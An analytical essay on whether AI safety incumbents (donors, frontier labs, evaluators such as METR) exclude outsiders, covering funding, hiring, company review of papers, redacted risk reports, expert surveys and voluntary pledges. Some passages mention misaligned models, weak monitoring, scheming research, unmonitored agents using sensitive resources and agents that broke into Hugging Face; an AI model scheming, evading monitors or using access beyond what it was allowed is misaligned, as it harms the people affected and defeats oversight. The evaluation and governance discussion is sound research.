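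The life science results add a further difficulty, because if a powerful incumbent discourages outsiders from trying at all, even a complete list of attempts would miss much of the incumbent's influence. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a list of leading scientists who had died, rather than a list of successful newcomers, and comparing their subfields with similar ones where the leading scientist had not died. They measured entry and citations, but not whether a new framing took over.

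To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose the cases before knowing the outcomes. For example, they could take every programme that a set of foundations funded in one decade to bring outsiders into an established field, and check who was making the decisions 30 years later.

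## What incumbents do to keep their positions

The study of life scientists suggests that incumbents can discourage outsiders without trying to. In AI safety, incumbents control most of the money and jobs, the best models and much of the evidence, and they influence who counts as an expert and where experts publish. Each of these advantages can protect their position but also has an ordinary explanation, such as protecting secrets or screening out bad work.

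### Money

A few like-minded donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments. Transformer reports that most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about transformative AI, because federal research agencies have shown little interest in alignment. Many of these donors, like Coefficient Giving, have close ties to effective altruism. They also fund much of the training for newcomers, including MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors.

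Concentrated funding can narrow a field even if every grant decision is fair. Suppose any given funder has a 30 per cent chance of backing an unusual proposal. With ten funders who judge independently, the proposal has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding at least one backer. If the ten share advisers and think alike, its chance is closer to 30 per cent, and applicants who know the odds are that low may never write the proposal.

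Money has already drawn some outsiders towards subjects popular in the field. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods, but some of these researchers took up the subject anyway. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was free pizza. Lentzos had described a similar pull in biosecurity, where the sums were larger.

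Effective altruists dominate AI safety funding partly because they took the subject seriously before other donors did. They did not push anyone out, but with funding this concentrated, unusual proposals are still hard to fund. The British government's alignment fund is a newer source of money, though AI companies also contribute to it.

### Jobs

An expert who joins an AI company gets better access to the models and usually earns far more. According to Transformer, the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. In return, the company gains some control over what the expert publishes.

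A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that during the company's review process, most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. Researchers who expected trouble with clearance wondered why they should start a project at all. Review can therefore deter critical research even if no paper is rejected.

Companies have good reasons to review papers, since a careless one could reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Ordinary quality control would apply the same bar to both. This is one person's account of one company, and former employees may remember an employer's faults better than its strengths.

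People who work for non-profits can also have conflicts of interest. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and others came from organisations linked to effective altruism. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers often have friends or partners at the companies they study. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts in good faith. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and a rule against hiring anyone with such ties would exclude many of them.

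Some departures that look like the removal of a dissenter have a simpler cause. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video production, to lead its public engagement. They parted ways a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of Sherman saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Most employers would probably have done the same, whatever they thought of outsiders.

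### Access to models and evidence

Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, so no university could build one to study. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, but the belief still draws researchers into companies.

Access to unpublished evidence may matter even more than access to the models. METR has seen more of this evidence than most outsiders. Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe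 by automating AI research. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

In the clearest case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed on 20 October Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report, however expert, would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

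Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company commented. That is to Anthropic's credit, though reviewers who know a company can veto their work may be more cautious from the start.

The terms were already changing. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The company can still remove non-public information.

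Anthropic used that right extensively in the first results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Closer access gave METR a better view of the company, but the public still could not check most of the reasoning.

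A smaller discrepancy is harder to explain by secrecy. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

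Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. It also withholds details that could help criminals. Both are serious reasons, and people who fear a race between developers have an extra motive to keep research methods from rivals. But a rival would learn very little from the admission that a published estimate of "less than two" might be slightly too low. Anthropic's staff may just have shortened a complicated passage for the public in a way that happened to favor the company.

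Anthropic also disclosed episodes that a company concerned only with its image would have left out, including training a model directly on misaligned behavior and letting unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, credits the company with disclosing more than it had to.

Anthropic's solution is to let a few trusted evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants more of the evidence itself made public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that scientists outside AI companies struggle to contribute to safety standards because they know much less than the companies do. These scientists would suffer in a catastrophe but gain less than company employees from faster progress, so they would probably strike a different balance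 between safety and speed. Publishing the evidence would also let them judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but her proposal would still spread influence more widely than Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company chooses which outsiders are well informed, and everyone else has to trust those outsiders.

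### Who counts as an expert

Any rule for deciding whose opinion on AI risk to seek will favour some backgrounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists.

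To take part, a person needed one of two qualifications:

- at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency
- at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk, which could include preprints if the community had taken them up

A nuclear safety engineer with 30 years' experience but no work on AI would probably have failed both tests, while someone with two years at an AI laboratory would have passed. Recruitment also relied partly on conference lists, referrals and participants' suggestions, which tend to reach people who already know one another. However, anyone could put themselves forward, and it is reasonable to require some knowledge of AI from people rating 24 AI risks.

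Catastrophic misuse and loss of control did not come out far ahead of the other risks, which suggests that these rules did not simply reproduce the incumbents' view. For each risk, the experts estimated the chance that by 2030 it would kill more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or do comparable damage to society. All the experts also named their three greatest concerns.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
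|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |

The experts rated concentration of power, which frontier safety frameworks mostly ignore, almost as high a risk as the dangers those frameworks were built to address. They also put the risk of catastrophe from environmental harm and inequality above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions.

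The exact probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and 79 per cent of their respondents came from Europe or North America. Experts rated severity only for subjects they said they knew, so the severity ratings for dangerous capabilities came largely from specialists in that subject. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th out of 24 on severity but eighth among all respondents' top concerns. Its low severity score may reflect who rated it, or the scale may not have captured what worried people.

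The choice of categories can also affect whether a subject is taken seriously. The survey asked about harm to AI systems, but its severity scale covered only human and institutional harms. Participants struggled to answer. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that the issue was unimportant.

The experts gave developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with nearly every risk. Critics could use that finding to demand penalties for developers, and developers could use it to argue that they should lead the response. The finding doesn't show which side is right, because the survey's definition of responsibility combined causing a harm, having the skill to prevent it and having a duty to act.

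### Forums instead of journals

AI safety researchers often publish on forums and company websites, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A biologist or lawyer usually builds a career on journal articles, and their university may give them no credit for a forum post, even a respected one. Insiders, meanwhile, may never read the journals. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they did not publish in the usual academic venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy.

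Hiring people you already know also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to check a stranger from the internet. A team that hires this way will mostly hire from its own circle, even without any hostility to outsiders.

Critics of this insularity worry mainly that it leads to errors. A 2025 paper compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years earlier to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had seen what they hoped to see. The paper took the risk of scheming seriously, but warned that a close-knit group convinced that powerful AI is near could over-interpret a model's behavior in the same way.

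Journals would not necessarily catch such mistakes. Machine learning reviewers are unpaid, and so many have had ChatGPT do their reviews that a leading conference issued a warning. Forum discussions are free to read and often detailed, so in one respect they are more open to outsiders than paywalled journals.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes a code of eight principles as a remedy that does not depend on journals. The code comes with a scoring system that conferences, funders and companies could apply. Its four levels of disclosure would let researchers protect dangerous or confidential details while showing reviewers enough to check a claim.

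In a pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim. Ten papers are a very small sample, but even allowing for sampling error, the true share with independent checks would be no more than about 28 per cent. Navaie also scored the papers alone while arguing for the code.

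The code could help outsiders by replacing personal trust with documents that anyone qualified can inspect. However, a team that adopts it alone takes on extra work and publishes later than its rivals, so Navaie expects that funders or conferences will have to require it. Someone would also have to decide which details are too dangerous to publish. If companies or their close associates made those decisions, they would keep much of the control that the code is meant to reduce.

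Some insiders defend a degree of insularity on principle. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement covering jobs, data centres and child safety would end up dropping extinction risk. Transformer reports that he also thinks it could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up. Leicht openly defends the dominant framing because he thinks it is correct, not to protect anyone's job.

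### Industry bodies and voluntary pledges

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum comes close to what Fligstein and McAdam call a governance unit, since it develops common safety practices within the field and its members are the companies that must follow them. Outside experts can advise it or receive its funding, but they are not members. Officials can consult this one body about how responsible developers behave, and it will describe its own members' practices.

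Rival companies also have a legitimate need for such a body. They have to warn one another about attacks and newly found weaknesses, and informal contacts between them can lead to accusations of collusion, as the antitrust suit of September 2026 showed. The forum has also paid for useful research, including part of the Active Site trial.

Voluntary pledges extend the same approach to governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The pledge has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did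 not sign it.

The words "where appropriate" could cover sensible exceptions. A small update to a model may not need a new outside test, and a tester without secure computers should not receive a dangerous model. But unless an independent body decides what is appropriate, a company can decide for its own model. The White House accord leaves a similar gap. Its signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic, for one, has chosen its own.

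Governments that disagree can often agree only on vague wording, so a weak pledge is not necessarily a trick. A later law may make the pledge firmer, as California's did with safety frameworks. In the meantime, weak pledges help incumbents if officials treat them as a reason to put off legislation.

### Diversion or a sincere invitation

Some sociologists think outsiders can strengthen the incumbents by accepting their invitations. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that AI companies depend on a network of investors, chip makers, cloud providers and officials. They say critics who want to hold the companies to account should study who controls that network, but instead spend their time on "decoys", questions that seem to challenge the companies but leave their power intact.

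Safety is one of the five decoys the paper describes. A virologist who helps a company build a better filter solves a real problem, but the work also makes the product easier to sell and supports the idea that the company should manage the danger. The virologist then has less time to ask who owns the company or who profits from it. Vertesi and colleagues stress that nobody has to plan this, and that well-meaning critics create some decoys themselves. They write that after 2023 many academics and charities, even those critical of AI, had to present their work as being about AI to get funding.

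Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, had made a similar argument from American history. Under President Truman, officials answered demands to protect black Americans from white mobs by promising safety from "lawless violence". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whom Chen cites, the policy goal then shifted from ending violence to modernising the police. Chen feared that AI's critics would likewise end up running audits and lose the chance to question how companies use data and labour.

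The decoy argument explains how companies could absorb their critics without bad faith, but it is very hard to disprove, because ignoring critics counts as a sign of a company's power and inviting them in counts as a decoy. Vertesi and colleagues also count regulation among the decoys, which leaves critics few ways to act that would not be suspect. If frontier models really can help to cause a disaster, somebody has to do the technical work, whoever benefits from it.

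Incumbents may instead want more outside expertise and have trouble getting it. When most academics dismissed AI safety, people in the field had little chance of recruiting them, and several of its experts have since called it too insular. Anthropic now works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face was recently a victim of another developer's agents, so a company that wanted a lenient evaluator would be unlikely to choose it.

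Good evaluators are also scarce. Anthropic says they need to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and must not hold shares in the company or depend on it. But people mostly learn how frontier models behave by working at a developer or with its close associates. Former employees have this knowledge but may still have friends at the developer. An independent outsider, such as a senior engineer from aviation, would need time to learn it.

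The field has no shortage of beginners. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The field can choose among thousands of young people who want to learn its approach, so it has less need to adapt to established experts who have their own.

A company may sincerely want a biologist's advice and still not intend to let the biologist stop a release. Vertesi and colleagues are most persuasive on the second point, but the recruitment problem better explains why so few senior outsiders have arrived.

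### How to tell defence from quality control

Motives are hard to observe, but researchers could compare how incumbents treat similar people or findings when only the convenience to incumbents differs.

| Practice | Comparison | Sign of a defended position |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Proposals that independent reviewers rate equally | Those that challenge the dominant framing win less often |
| Company review of papers | Favourable and unfavourable findings of similar quality | Unfavourable ones take longer or never appear |
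| Hiring | Critics who took a company job and critics who declined one | Only those who took the job stop criticising |
| Access | Evaluators who wrote harsh reports and those who wrote mild ones | The harsh ones do not get invited back |
| Redactions | Deleted passages, read by people with no stake in the company | Many would embarrass it without helping rivals or attackers |

The little available evidence is mixed. The former OpenAI researcher's account of a lower bar for good news fits the second row. METR's record counts against the suspicion about access, because Anthropic gave it much closer access in October after METR's critical review in May. But METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would have attracted attention, so the treatment of a less prominent evaluator would be a better test.

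The comparison for hiring would take the longest, because critics who accept a job may already have been changing their minds. The comparison for redactions would be the quickest, because the redacted passages already exist and a few qualified readers could sort them in weeks. Companies could provide the passages voluntarily, or a state attorney general could subpoena them.
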